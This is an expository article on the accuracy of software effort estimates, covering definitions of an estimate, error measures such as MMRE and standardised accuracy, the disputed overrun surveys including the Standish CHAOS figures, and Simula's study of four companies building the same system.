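# The accuracy of software effort estimates: expert judgement, comparable projects and component counts

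## What an effort estimate is and how its error is measured

A software effort estimate is a forecast of how much work a piece of software will take, whether it is a whole system for a government agency or one small change to an existing program. Companies use these estimates to price contracts, set budgets and decide how many people a project needs. The estimates are often too low. Surveys commonly find that projects take around 30 per cent more work than estimated, although researchers dispute the figure.

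Effort is the amount of work a project takes, measured in person-hours or person-months. Five people who work for two months put in ten person-months. Effort differs from calendar time, which is two months in this example, and from price, which also depends on wages, profit and what the client is willing to pay. A project can take exactly the estimated effort and still finish late, for example if half the team spends the spring on another project.

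### Four meanings of "estimate"

The word "estimate" has several meanings, which causes problems when someone compares an estimate with the actual effort. *Software effort estimation terminology* (Grimstad, Jørgensen and Moløkken-Østvold, 2005) distinguishes four numbers that people in the industry all call an estimate. The most likely effort is an honest forecast of what the job will most probably take. The planned effort is what the project leader schedules, typically the most likely effort plus an allowance for problems. The budget is the amount the organisation sets aside, which should be large enough that the project rarely exceeds it. The bid is the figure behind the price a company offers its client, and a company that badly wants the contract may set it well below what its own developers expect.

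These numbers differ because effort is uncertain and the uncertainty is lopsided. No task can take less than zero hours, but there is hardly any limit to how long one can take. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen (2018), in *Time Predictions*, illustrate this with 1,000 imaginary drives to work. The most common driving time is about 30 minutes, but only about 30 per cent of the drives take 30 minutes or less. A driver who wants to be 90 per cent sure of arriving on time has to allow 55 minutes. Both 30 and 55 minutes are reasonable estimates of how long the drive takes, and software projects have the same problem on a larger scale.

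Because of this lopsidedness, adding up the most likely effort of every task also tends to give too low a total. The few tasks that go badly wrong add more hours than the quick ones save. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen describe a project with 443 recorded tasks, in which the estimate was too high for 215 and too low for only 196. The project still took 3,130 hours against an estimated 2,723, an overrun of 15 per cent.

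Developers rarely state what they mean by an estimate. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen describe software developers who estimated the effort for a programming task and then had to explain their figure. The largest group, 37 per cent, meant the effort if nothing went wrong, which is a best case rather than a forecast. Another 27 per cent meant the most likely effort, 9 per cent meant a cautious figure that they would very likely stay within, and 5 per cent meant a figure they were as likely to exceed as not. The remaining 22 per cent could not say what they had meant.

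Accuracy figures are misleading when they mix these numbers. Suppose the most likely effort for a job is 100 hours, the planned effort with a 20 per cent buffer is 120, and the job takes 110. For the same performance, a company that recorded the most likely effort would report going 10 per cent over, while one that recorded the planned effort would report coming in about 8 per cent under.

Grimstad and colleagues logged the projects of a Norwegian software company for two years. They asked for the most likely effort every time, but in most cases they got either a figure with a buffer of varying size or the number the company had agreed with its customer. Projects with a true most-likely estimate ran 11 per cent over on average, while projects with a buffered estimate used 8 per cent less effort than estimated. When the researchers removed the buffers, the buffered projects also ran about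 10 per cent over. The software could also change between estimate and delivery, and one project's overrun fell from 50 per cent to 10 per cent when the researchers adjusted for functions the team had added.

A 2003 survey by the Simula group found that government projects missed their most likely effort by more than private ones did. The survey did not measure overruns against budgets, which were probably much smaller because budgets typically include a buffer on top of the most likely effort. Norway's largest morning newspaper also confused the two in a front-page story about yearly overruns of 6 billion kroner, and some members of parliament took it as evidence of wasted public money.

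Grimstad and colleagues checked eight popular textbooks and 23 research papers on estimation accuracy, and found that only one textbook and two papers made clear what "effort estimate" meant. For most of the older accuracy figures, readers therefore cannot tell which number the researchers compared with the actual effort.

### Three families of method

Expert judgement is the most common way to estimate effort. A developer or project leader reads the requirements and estimates how many hours the work will take. They may break the work into tasks, use a checklist or discuss it in a group, but the method still counts as expert judgement as long as the last step, from understanding the work to a number of hours, is intuitive.

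Comparable-project estimation, also known as estimation by analogy, bases the forecast on the actual effort recorded for similar finished projects. The estimator describes the new project by a few features, such as size, programming language and team experience, then looks up the finished projects that resemble it most. *When Does Combining Software-Effort Estimates Help?* (Ihsine and Ihsine, 2026) uses a typical computerised version, which puts all the features on a common scale and picks the three nearest projects. A person can do the same with a list of old projects, though this involves some judgement.

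The remaining family feeds component counts into a formula. Someone counts parts of the planned system, such as screens, data tables or transactions, and usually weights them by difficulty to get a size. Function points are the best-known standardised count. The formula then turns size into effort, often in the form

$$\text{effort} = a \times \text{size}^{\,b}$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants that come from finished projects. If $b$ is 1.1, a system twice as large takes about 2.14 times the effort. Models such as COCOMO add corrections for things like the ability of the team. The constants matter a great deal, and a company that borrows them from other firms' projects can get very inaccurate answers. Fitting them to the company's own past projects is called calibration.

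Many teams today estimate in story points instead of hours. Story points are a unitless measure of how large a task is relative to the team's other tasks. *A deep learning model for estimating story points* (2016) defines them so that a two-point task should take twice the effort of a one-point task. The rating is usually expert judgement by a group. In planning poker, each developer picks a numbered card, everyone reveals their card at the same moment, and the team discusses the differences until it agrees. To turn points into a schedule, the team uses its velocity, the number of points it completes per work period. A team that completes four three-point tasks in one period has a velocity of twelve. Different teams may rate the same task differently, according to *Agile Story-Point Estimation* (2026), so comparing raw points between teams makes little sense.

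### Measuring the miss

Studies in this field mostly use two formulas to measure the error of an estimate. Overrun is the actual effort minus the estimated effort, divided by the estimate, so it is positive when a project took more effort than estimated and negative when it took less. Relative error divides the absolute value of the same difference by the actual effort, and therefore doesn't show whether the estimate was too high or too low.

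$$\text{overrun} = \frac{\text{actual} - \text{estimate}}{\text{estimate}} \qquad\qquad \text{relative error} = \frac{|\text{actual} - \text{estimate}|}{\text{actual}}$$

If a job estimated at 100 hours takes 150, the overrun is 50 per cent of the estimate (50/100), but the relative error is 33 per cent because it is measured against the actual hours (50/150). Anyone who reads "33 per cent error" as "33 per cent over the estimate" will therefore underestimate the overrun.

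Researchers judge a method on $n$ projects by the average of its relative errors, called the mean magnitude of relative error (MMRE), or by the share of its estimates with a relative error of at most 25 per cent, called PRED(25).

$$\text{mean relative error} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|\text{actual}_i - \text{estimate}_i|}{\text{actual}_i} \qquad\qquad \text{PRED(25)} = \frac{\text{number of projects with relative error} \le 25\%}{n}$$

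An estimate counts as a hit if it is within 25 per cent of the actual effort. A job can therefore overrun its estimate by a third and still be a hit (100 hours estimated, 133 spent), but a job that comes in more than 20 per cent under its estimate is a miss.

Many researchers consider a model good if its mean relative error is at most 20 per cent and its PRED(25) is at least 75 per cent. In *A Critique of How We Measure and Interpret the Accuracy*, Jørgensen checked the 1985 paper usually cited for these thresholds. He found no evidence for them, only undocumented claims, such as that most researchers had settled on the PRED figure.

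A worse problem is that relative error treats high and low estimates differently:

| Estimate (hours) | Actual (hours) | Overrun | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 150 | +50% | 33% |
| 150 | 100 | −33% | 50% |
| 10 | 100 | +900% | 90% |
| 100 | 10 | −90% | 900% |

The bottom two rows use an example from *Evaluating Prediction Systems in Software Project Estimation* (Shepperd and MacDonell, 2012). Both estimates are off by 90 hours, but their relative errors differ by a factor of ten. An estimate cannot go below zero hours, which gives a relative error of 100 per cent however long the job takes. The relative error of an underestimate therefore cannot exceed 100 per cent, while that of an overestimate has no upper limit. In a more troubling example from Jørgensen, a company estimates 1,000 hours. If the project takes 3,000 hours, the relative error is 67 per cent, but if it takes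 590, the relative error is 69 per cent. This measure rates the estimate as better when the project takes three times as long as planned, and managers would probably disagree.

A method can therefore improve its score by producing low estimates. Imagine a set of jobs that look alike in advance, half of which take 50 hours and half 150. An estimator who always answers 100, the true average, is off by 100 per cent on the short jobs and 33 per cent on the long ones, so the mean relative error is 67 per cent. An estimator who always answers 50 is exactly right on the short jobs and 67 per cent off on the long ones, so the mean is 33 per cent. Both miss by 50 hours per job on average, but a company that relied on the second estimator would plan for half the work it had to do.

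This has distorted published research. The simulations in *A Simulation Study of the Model Evaluation Criterion MMRE* (2002) showed that choosing the model with the lowest mean relative error does not select the best one, which puts 15 to 25 years of published comparisons in doubt. Shepperd and MacDonell found an example in Shepperd's own earlier work, on a data set of 18 projects. Comparable-project estimation had a mean relative error of 39 per cent and a regression formula had 86 per cent, so the original paper concluded that the comparable-project method was more accurate. When they compared the average size of the miss instead, the regression was slightly ahead (124.7 against 136.0), but the difference was not statistically significant. One project helps to explain the reversal. The comparable-project method forecast 123 for a project that took 992, and this miss of 869 counts as a relative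 error of less than 90 per cent.

Their replacement is standardised accuracy, which compares a method with random guessing. For each project in a data set, the random guess is simply the actual effort of some other project in the set, picked blindly. A computer repeats this about 1,000 times to find out how large the average miss from guessing is. Then

$$\text{standardised accuracy} = \left(1 - \frac{\text{mean absolute error of the method}}{\text{mean absolute error of random guessing}}\right) \times 100$$

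A perfect method scores 100, guessing scores 0, and a method that does worse than guessing has a negative score. A published study had compared two methods on 16 telecoms projects and found one better than the other, but Shepperd and MacDonell calculated that they scored −17 and −3. The mean relative errors of 99 and 84 per cent did not reveal this because nobody had calculated the error from guessing, which is about 86 per cent. On a data set that small, a method would have to score about 26 for luck to be an unlikely explanation.

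Standardised accuracy ignores the direction of errors, so it cannot show that a method always estimates low. Large projects also dominate it, because a 10 per cent miss on a 10,000-hour project counts as much as an estimate of zero for a 1,000-hour project. Kitchenham, Pickard and colleagues (2001) preferred to examine the whole distribution of estimate divided by actual, including its centre, spread and skew, rather than a single number. Ihsine and Ihsine take the logarithm of that ratio, so that an estimate of half the actual effort counts as the same size of error as an estimate of double. *Agile Software Effort Estimation using Regression Techniques* (2025) still lists mean relative error and PRED among its criteria.

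### Bias and inconsistency

None of these averages shows what kind of mistake the estimators are making. Suppose a job takes 100 hours, and two companies each ask four of their developers to estimate it. At company A all four answer 70. At company B they answer 60, 80, 120 and 140. The mean relative error is 30 per cent at both companies, although company A's estimates are all too low and company B's are too high as often as they are too low.

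Company A's estimates are biased because its developers agree with each other but are all too low. If they are low by the same proportion on every job, the company can correct the estimates by dividing each one by 0.7. Company B's four estimates average exactly 100, so they have no bias, but they are inconsistent, meaning that the number depends on who gives it. A single developer can also be inconsistent, giving different answers for the same job on different days. No correction factor will fix inconsistency, but averaging several people's estimates will help.

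Most real estimators have both problems at once, and squared errors make it possible to split them:

$$\text{mean squared error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

If four developers answer 50, 60, 80 and 90 for the 100-hour job, their average is 70, so the bias is −30 and its square is 900. The variance of the answers around 70 is 250. The mean squared error is the sum of the two, 1,150, and a perfect correction for bias would still leave the 250. A correction taken from past projects will not be perfect, because it only works if the bias stays the same. Ihsine and Ihsine tried subtracting each method's average past error from its new estimates, but only as a side check, because they did not want to assume that future bias would match past bias.

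### Estimates that change the work

An effort estimate, unlike a weather forecast, affects what it predicts, because the people doing the work usually know the estimate and have some freedom in what they deliver.

If the estimate is too high, the work can expand to fill it, an effect known as Parkinson's law. Developers polish the product, write more documentation or slow down. Jørgensen describes a company that rewarded the project leaders with the most accurate estimates. Estimates went up and productivity went down, because the leaders had realised they could safely meet their estimates by asking for too many hours and using any left over for improvements. The company soon dropped the scheme.

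If an estimate is too low, the team can cut the work to fit, and the estimate can then look excellent in a survey. One of the three Simula authors was the solution architect on a project with about 40 people and a fixed deadline. Part of the work ran two weeks late, but the team still delivered every function on time and on budget by doing less testing than it had promised. Luckily, only minor failures followed.

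Moderate pressure to lower an estimate may raise productivity. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen cite a study of software teams whose clients had bargained their estimates down. Teams whose estimates were cut by up to 20 per cent were more productive than teams that kept their original figure, but productivity tended to fall again with deeper cuts. Low estimates can also reduce quality. In an experiment by Jørgensen and Dag Sjøberg, programmers made more errors when the estimate was 40 per cent below what their previous work suggested.

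Adding 30 per cent to all estimates does not reliably correct low ones, because a project leader who knows about the increase can subtract it in advance or use the extra hours to build a bigger product. Because teams can adjust their work to fit the estimate, a small measured error partly reflects good forecasting and partly reflects the team's ability to hit a number, and the two are very hard to separate afterwards.

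When a formula is tested on old project records, nobody on those projects was working to its estimate, so Jørgensen considers such tests free of this problem. But the recorded effort still includes any padding and corner-cutting from the time. If a researcher compares the formula with an estimate that a person made before the project began, the person probably has an advantage, because the team had that estimate to aim at.

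## Surveys of project overruns and the dispute over their size

The usual figure of about 30 per cent for the average overrun comes from a few surveys, most of them from the 1980s and early 1990s. In *A Review of Surveys on Software Effort Estimation* (2003), Moløkken and Jørgensen gathered the ten they could find and concluded that 60 to 80 per cent of projects go over budget or over schedule, with an average overrun in effort or cost of 30 to 40 per cent. A much higher figure from the Standish Group, an American research and consulting firm, was already widely cited. The firm's wording was inconsistent, so the average cost overrun it reported could be read as 89 per cent or possibly 189 per cent.

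### The surveys behind the 30 to 40 per cent

Six of the ten surveys measured overruns. Five are named after their first authors (Jenkins, Phan, Heemstra, Lederer and Bergeron), and the sixth is the Standish Group's.

| Survey | Country | Replies (response rate) | Average cost overrun | Projects over budget | Projects late |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jenkins, 1984 | US | 72 projects (unknown) | 34% (median) | 61% | 65% |
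| Phan, 1988 | US | 191 (23%) | 33% | – | – |
| Heemstra, 1989 | Netherlands | 598 (22.5%) | – | 70% | 80% |
| Lederer, 1991 | US | 112 (28%) | – | 63% | – |
| Bergeron, 1992 | Canada | 89 (24%) | 33% | – | – |
| Standish, 1994 | US | 365 (unknown) | 89% | 84% | 84% |

The other four surveys, from New Zealand, Britain and South Africa, had higher response rates (41 to 51 per cent) but covered methods, risks and attitudes instead.

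None of the ten surveys used a random sample. Some researchers wrote to members of a professional society, some deliberately picked large companies, and some asked their first respondents to suggest others. Only Jenkins and his colleagues interviewed people in person. Where the response rate is known, about three quarters of the people who received a questionnaire about overruns did not return it. It's hard to know how this biased the results, since managers with an embarrassing project may have been less willing to reply or more eager to talk about it. Moløkken and Jørgensen suspected that managers under-report overruns and over-report trouble caused by customers.

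The 30 to 40 per cent figure therefore depends mostly on three numbers, 34, 33 and 33, backed by a few case studies. The three agree suspiciously well, but they don't measure the same thing. The 34 per cent from the Jenkins survey is a median, meaning that half the projects had a larger overrun. *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022) lists the same survey with a mean cost overrun of 66.7 per cent and a worst case of 525 per cent.

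The Bergeron figure has a different problem, in that it is unclear which formula the survey used. *Effort and Schedule Estimation of Software Development Projects* (Moløkken-Østvold, 2004), a thesis by the 2003 review's first author, gives the formula as the absolute difference between actual and estimate, divided by the estimate. Like relative error, this formula ignores the direction of a miss, so its average is always at least as large as the average overrun. Flyvbjerg and colleagues give the formula without the absolute value.

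The surveys also differ on whether large projects overrun more often. In the Dutch survey, 55 per cent of the very large projects, those above 200 person-months, overran by more than 10 per cent, compared with 28 per cent of all projects. Jenkins found overruns equally common among small, medium and large projects. The Dutch figures also imply that most overruns were small, since 70 per cent of projects went over budget but only 28 per cent did so by 10 per cent or more. In the Canadian survey, by contrast, 58 per cent of projects overran by more than 20 per cent.

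Two of the surveys asked managers why projects overran. Phan's respondents blamed over-optimistic estimates (51 per cent) about as often as changes to the design or implementation (50 per cent). Lederer's respondents ranked frequent change requests from users first among 24 causes. These are the opinions of people with an interest in the answer. Moløkken and Jørgensen add that "over-optimistic" can be the wrong word, because they had seen many projects begin with a realistic estimate that management thought too high and pressed the estimators to reduce.

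### Interviews with Norwegian project managers

Moløkken-Østvold and his colleagues at the Simula Research Laboratory in Norway ran their own survey, designed to avoid some of these weaknesses. They grouped Norwegian software companies by size and type and drew a random sample from each group. Between February and November 2003 they interviewed senior managers at 18 companies and the managers of 52 projects. Each company supplied its most recently completed projects of at least 100 hours, a rule meant to stop it from picking its favourites. The researchers took each project's estimate to be the effort considered most likely when the decision to start was made.

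Eight projects dropped out, mostly because nobody had properly tracked the hours, and two more had been abandoned. Of the remaining 42, 76 per cent took more effort than estimated, 19 per cent took less and 5 per cent matched the estimate. The average overrun was 41 per cent and the median was 21 per cent. The project with the largest overrun took almost three times its estimated effort.

The 41 per cent comes from a "balanced" measure, which divides the difference between the estimate and the actual effort by whichever is smaller. This gives the ordinary figure for projects that overran but makes underruns look larger. A 100-hour job estimated at 188 hours, for example, scores −88 per cent instead of −47. The ordinary formula would therefore give an average somewhat above 41 per cent.

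The senior managers were more optimistic. On average, they guessed that their company's projects took about 16 per cent more than estimated. They also believed that 45 per cent of the past year's projects had finished on time, within the estimate and with all the required functions. Five of the 44 projects that the researchers could assess, or 11 per cent, had done so. The two sets of projects are not identical, but the gap is wide. It suggests that questionnaires answered from memory may understate overruns, which is a concern for most of the older surveys.

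Overruns also varied with the type of client. Public projects overran by 67 per cent on average and private ones by 21 per cent. Projects for an outside client had a median overrun of 35 per cent, against 5 per cent for in-house work, although with only 11 in-house projects this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.07). The difference fits the explanation Jørgensen (2014) favours in *What We Do and Don’t Know about Software Development Effort Estimation*, that price competition selects bids that are too low.

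### The Standish Group's 189 per cent

The most famous overrun figure comes from the Standish Group's *CHAOS* (1995), generally known as the 1994 CHAOS report. The firm surveyed 365 IT executives, whose answers covered 8,380 applications. It classed 16.2 per cent of projects as "successful", meaning they finished on time and on budget with every planned function. Another 52.7 per cent were "challenged", meaning completed but late, over budget and short of functions, and companies had cancelled the remaining 31.1 per cent.

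Under the survey's definitions, a project that finishes two weeks late, but on budget and with every function, is not successful and does not literally qualify as challenged either. The 84 per cent that Moløkken and Jørgensen list as "over budget" for this survey appears to be the share of all projects that did not succeed, including the cancelled ones.

The report gives the average cost of challenged and cancelled projects as 189 per cent of the original estimate, which is an overrun of 89 per cent. But the next sentence gives "average cost overruns" of 178, 182 and 214 per cent for large, medium and small companies, which makes the 189 per cent look like an overrun too.

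Judging by the report's own table, the intended average overrun was almost certainly 89 per cent. According to the text, almost a third of these projects had cost overruns of "150 to 200%". In the table, only 10.2 per cent of responses were 101 to 200 per cent over the estimate, while 29.6 per cent were 51 to 100 per cent over. The text and the table match only if the text gives total cost as a percentage of the estimate, so that "150 to 200%" means 50 to 100 per cent over. The figures for time overruns match in the same way.

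The Standish Group's 1994 figure put project costs at 189 per cent of the original estimates, an overrun of 89 per cent, but many readers took it to mean a 189 per cent overrun. For their 2006 critique, *How Large Are Software Cost Overruns?*, Jørgensen and Moløkken checked 50 web documents that quoted the figure and found that half made this mistake. A later Standish Group report made it too, stating that cost overruns fell from "189% over the original cost estimates" in 1994 to 45 per cent in the group's 2000 survey. The fall was actually from 89 to 45 per cent, less than a third of the reported improvement.

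The mistake affected how projects were judged. Jørgensen and Moløkken describe a project that cost about two and a half times its estimate, and a report that excused the 146 per cent overrun on the grounds that it was below the industry average of 189 per cent.

An overrun of 89 per cent is still more than double what the other surveys found. The Standish average leaves out successful projects, but these were 16 per cent of the total, too few to explain the gap. Including them with no overrun would lower the average only to about 75 per cent.

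The choice of projects could explain much more. According to a later Standish publication that Jørgensen and Moløkken found, the firm's 1994 method was to contact a random sample of top IT executives, "asking them to share failure stories". If the firm did ask for failure stories, the average describes projects that executives remembered as failures. When the researchers asked the firm how it had selected its projects, it replied that explaining this would be like giving away the business for free.

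The questionnaire may have added to the problem. Moløkken and Jørgensen inspected a version on the firm's website and found no option for a project that had finished under its estimate. Respondents apparently had to record such a project as "less than 20% overrun". The lowest band in the published table is also "under 20%", with no separate band for underruns. If so, a project that came in 30 per cent under budget would have raised the average overrun.

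Jim Johnson, the founder of the Standish Group, defended the firm's research in a 2006 interview, Hartmann's *Jim Johnson of the Standish Group*. "We're not asking for 'failure' projects," he said. He described the original study as a broad mass mailing, "perhaps somewhat random because of the low response level". The firm pays participants so that it does not hear only from those who want to influence the result, and it keeps company data confidential because nobody would supply it otherwise. He said the methodology had always been public.

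Some of this is reasonable, since confidentiality is normal for this kind of data and a firm can publish its method while keeping its data private. But a low response makes a sample less random, because people who reply differ from those who don't. The denial about failure projects is also hard to reconcile with the firm's description of its 1994 request. And if the method had been public, the firm would have had no need to refuse when two researchers asked about it. Johnson and Mulder (2016) write in *CHAOS Chronicles, focusing on failures and possible improvements in IT projects* that the firm kept its data private for 22 years and then opened the database to partner universities.

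The Chaos Report's definitions would be flawed even with a better sample. Eveleens and Verhoef (2010), in *The Rise and Fall of the Chaos Report Figures*, applied them to 5,457 forecasts from 1,211 projects and found that the resulting figures did not reflect what had happened in those organisations at all. One of their objections is that the accuracy measure is one-sided. A company that always budgets twice what it needs never goes over budget, so its cost forecasts all pass the test despite being badly wrong. If a company's forecasts are typically within 5 per cent, half of them high and half low, it still fails the test on half its projects because they go over budget. This gives managers who use such a definition a good reason to pad their estimates.

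Eveleens and Verhoef also object to averaging across organisations whose forecasts have different and unknown biases. The same objection applies to the 30 to 40 per cent figure, since the surveys behind it probably mixed cautious budgets with optimistic best guesses.

In the interview, Johnson conceded part of the argument about success. He said a project can miss its budget, deadline and planned functions and still be very valuable to the company that paid for it, and he advised against lumping challenged projects together with failed ones.

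### What the average hides

Even an accurately calculated average can mislead, because one project with a very large overrun can raise it substantially. Suppose a company finishes ten projects, each estimated at 1,000 hours. In the second row of the table, only the last project has changed.

| Overruns of the ten projects (per cent) | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| −20, −10, 0, 0, 10, 10, 20, 20, 30, 40 | 10% | 10% |
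| −20, −10, 0, 0, 10, 10, 20, 20, 30, 400 | 46% | 10% |

One project that took five times its estimate more than quadruples the mean overrun but leaves the median unchanged. A project leader can use the median to see what a typical project looks like, while the company needs the mean to work out how many hours it has to pay for, in this case 14,600 instead of the planned 10,000.

Flyvbjerg and colleagues collected data on 5,392 IT projects completed between 2002 and 2014, with a total cost of 56.5 billion dollars. About half came from US federal agencies through freedom of information requests, and the rest from companies that agreed to share their records. They had both estimated and actual costs for 4,677 of the projects. On average the actual cost was 1.8 times the estimate, but the median ratio was 1.0, so the typical project came in on budget.

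The largest ratio of cost to budget, 280, came from a small job to customise workflow software, which had a budget of 1,500 dollars and cost 425,000. When researchers average the ratios, that job counts as much as a billion-dollar system, and it alone raises the average overrun of the whole data set by 6 percentage points.

To describe the tail, the researchers fitted a power law, a distribution in which very large values are rare but far more common than under a bell curve. The fit starts at projects that cost more than double their estimate, of which there were 495, about a tenth of the total. Among those projects, the share whose cost is more than $x$ times the estimate is

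$$P(\text{ratio} > x) = \left(\frac{x}{2}\right)^{-1.3}, \qquad x > 2$$

Under this formula, about 41 per cent of the projects that cost more than double their estimates cost more than four times the estimate, 12 per cent more than ten times and 5 per cent more than twenty times. The average ratio of actual to estimated cost among all the projects that cost more than double is about 8.7. By a rough calculation, the ratio for the other nine tenths of projects must average about 1.0, so practically the whole 80 per cent average overrun comes from one project in ten.

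A power law this flat has an infinite variance, so the measured spread keeps growing as more projects are added. Flyvbjerg and colleagues overstate the problem when they write that the average overrun for IT projects does not exist, because the average is finite under their best fit. It becomes infinite only when they refit the curve to the most extreme projects, starting somewhere between about 7 and 19 times the estimate. Real budgets also have limits, because at some point a company cancels the project or goes bankrupt. Even so, an average from a few dozen projects depends heavily on whether they include a disaster.

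Most of this evidence concerns cost. Flyvbjerg and colleagues had effort figures for only 158 projects, and a power law fitted those too, with a slightly thinner tail. An earlier study by Little, which measured calendar time for 106 projects at one company, found a lognormal distribution, which is also lopsided but has less extreme outliers. When Flyvbjerg and colleagues tested a lognormal curve on their cost data, the power law fitted better.

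They attribute the tail to dependencies between the parts of an IT system, which let trouble in one part spread to others. They tested the idea in a simulation with 300 components. About half had no connections, most of the others had between one and five, one had 25 and one had 75. In each of 5,000 runs, a random component went over its cost by a random amount, and every component that depended on it, directly or indirectly, went over by the same amount. The project totals roughly followed a power law. This shows that the mechanism can work, but a fairly lopsided result was to be expected because the researchers had built in a few extremely well-connected components and assumed that problems spread at full strength.

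Only 29 of the 367 firms the researchers approached took part, although some were consultancies with data on many clients. Flyvbjerg and colleagues argue that this makes their results too favourable, since firms that track their costs and are willing to show them probably manage projects better than the rest. The data also leave out cancelled projects. Both points are plausible and could help explain why overruns and underruns were about equally common in this sample, whereas most projects in the older surveys overran.

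The results may also differ partly because the studies define the estimate differently. The estimates in this data set came from final business cases, after negotiation inside the organisation, and some included a contingency of up to 15 per cent. In the Norwegian survey, the researchers deliberately asked for the most likely effort. Similar projects could easily have a median overrun of zero when measured against a somewhat padded budget and 21 per cent when measured against a best guess.

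### Accuracy since the 1980s

Jørgensen's 2014 summary puts the average overrun at around 30 per cent and finds that accuracy has not changed much since the 1980s, but the surveys are too crude to prove this. The Norwegian results look better than those of the 1984 Jenkins interviews if one compares the Norwegian median effort overrun (21 per cent) with Jenkins's median cost overrun (34 per cent). They look worse if one compares effort with effort, since the Norwegian average was 41 per cent and Flyvbjerg and colleagues list 36 per cent for Jenkins. A 2003 British survey by Sauer and Cuthbertson found an average cost overrun of only 18 per cent, but its respondents had selected themselves. Samples like these could easily miss a moderate improvement or decline.

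Only the Standish Group reported a large fall in the average cost overrun, from 189 per cent in 1994 to 142 in 1996, 69 in 1998, 45 in 2000 and 43 in 2002. The first drop surprised the firm. According to InfoQ, a software news site, Johnson and his colleagues held back the 1996 survey while they looked for the cause, because cancellations had risen from 31 to 40 per cent over the same two years. They eventually attributed the shift to changes in how companies planned and ran projects in the mid-1990s, and the Standish Group's *CHAOS* (1999) credits a trend towards smaller projects.

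Smaller projects may well have contributed to the drop, but part of it came from the confusion between 189 and 89. Jørgensen thinks most of the rest came from better sampling, as Standish moved from a collection of problem projects to a more representative one. The later Standish figures are close to what other surveys had found since 1984. By 2016, Johnson and Mulder were themselves reporting "very little improvement" in recent years.

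The best evidence on whether overruns have changed over time comes from Flyvbjerg and colleagues, whose data cover thousands of projects under one definition of overrun. They found no significant change in the size of cost overruns from 2002 to 2014 (p = 0.737). For later years they cite the US Department of Defense, which reported that 35 per cent of its IT projects were within budget in the 2020 fiscal year. That leaves about 65 per cent over budget, in the middle of the 61 to 70 per cent that Jenkins, Heemstra and Lederer found in the 1980s and early 1990s, although one department's projects can't represent a whole industry.

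## One specification, thirty-five bids and four finished systems

The overrun surveys compare projects that all differ from one another, so they can't show how much the effort depends on the software and how much on the company that builds it. Separating the two requires several companies to build the same system, and clients have little reason to pay for that. *Variability and Reproducibility in Software Engineering* (Anda, Sjøberg and Mockus, 2009) describes a study in which the Simula Research Laboratory sent one specification to 81 software companies operating in Norway, received 35 bids and paid four of the bidders to build the system independently.

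### The bids

Simula's software engineering department needed a web-based system to keep track of its empirical studies. The 11-page specification contained nine use cases, which are step-by-step descriptions of things a user does with the system, such as logging in or editing a study's record. The logic was simple, and the companies considered the system well specified.

Their fixed-price bids still ranged from 21,000 to 559,500 Norwegian kroner (about 2,700 to 71,000 euros), a factor of 27, according to a companion study, Anda, Benestad and Hove's *A Multiple-Case Study of Software Effort Estimation based on Use Case Points* (2005). No company used a component count, and the effort estimates in the bids ranged from 78 to 654 hours, with a mean of 275.

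Anda and colleagues compared this spread with that in other industries by dividing the average price by the standard deviation, so a higher number means closer agreement. The 35 bids scored 1.5. A tender among 30 companies from Eastern Europe and Asia scored 1.6, so the wide spread is not unique to Norway. Bids for six Norwegian road-building projects of similar value scored more than three times as high on average. Larger road projects scored higher still, so bids for large software systems might also agree better than these 35 did.

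Some of the spread came from an earlier round of pricing. Seventeen of the 35 companies had already given Simula a rough price for a smaller version of the system, based on a brief and incomplete description. Jørgensen and Carelius (2004), in *An empirical study of software project bidding*, found that these 17 later bid about 70 per cent more on average than the others, although all 35 were now bidding on the same specification. They think the early round made the companies more cautious. Jørgensen, in *How to Avoid Selecting Providers with Bids Based on Over-Optimistic Cost Estimates*, adds that companies involved early probably understood better how complex the system was. He also reports that bidders with documented relevant experience bid 60 per cent more on average than those without it.

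### The four projects

The researchers excluded companies too small to supply a team of three, bids with little analysis of the system, and bids without a schedule or a breakdown of the planned work. They also excluded proposals to adapt an existing web publishing system, because they wanted to study programming from scratch. Eight companies remained, and the researchers chose four that differed as much as possible in price.

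The researchers kept other conditions as similar as they could. Every team had a project manager and two developers with at least three years of relevant experience, and all four teams wrote in Java. Simula's staff dealt with each team through the same issue-tracking system. The developers filled in time sheets every day, and a research assistant checked them. The companies learned only at the contract meeting that three others would be building the same system.

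| | Company A | Company B | Company C | Company D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price (kroner) | 160,000 | 360,000 | 70,000 | 450,000 |
| Company's own estimate (hours) | 220 | 341 | 100 | 650 |
| Actual effort (hours) | 587 | 943 | 431 | 829 |
| Effort overrun | 167% | 177% | 331% | 28% |
| Weeks to delivery | 12–13 | 12–13 | 11 | 9 |
| Reliability | good | good | poor | fair |
| Usability | good | fair | fair | good |
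| Maintainability | good | poor | poor | good |

Jørgensen's paper on over-optimistic bids reports cost overruns of 130 to 174 per cent for projects A, B and C and 15 per cent for D. These figures differ from those in the table, which uses the hours in the companion study. By both measures, D was far closer to its estimate than the others.

All four companies delivered late. Only 14 of the 35 bidders had named a delivery time, and the average was 54 days. Company A finished 58 per cent behind schedule, so it must have promised the system in about eight weeks. Company B had agreed to the longest schedule and Company D to the second longest, but D finished first. D's developers worked full time in the same room, while the other companies had some people working on the project only part time.

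Halfway through, Company A's project manager said he was tempted to cancel the project to avoid losing more money. The consultant who had made the estimate did no further work on the project, and one developer left for a long holiday and had to be replaced. The company still finished the job to its usual standard to protect its reputation. Simula got a better system than it had paid for, but on a large project Company A would probably have had to renegotiate the price.

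Company B spent the most hours. Its developers worked in different offices and, judging by when they submitted their code, may have collaborated very little. They took their design method from a textbook, possibly because they thought a research laboratory would expect it, and produced a design that was too complex for such a small system.

Company C charged by far the lowest price, but it needed 155 hours of help from Simula's staff, compared with 85 to 108 for each of the others. D's price was 6.4 times C's, but if the staff time is included at 60 euros an hour, D's system cost 3.4 times as much as C's.

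### Which results were reproducible

Anda and colleagues used the same score, the average divided by the standard deviation, to rate how reproducible each part of the work was. They called reproducibility low for scores below 2.5, medium from 2.5 to 7, and high from 7 up. They chose these limits partly by looking at their own results, so the labels are only a rough guide.

Reproducibility was rated low for price, planned schedule, schedule overrun, reliability and maintainability. It was medium for the planned development process and the hours of help the client had to provide, and high only for the actual time to delivery and the usability of the finished systems.

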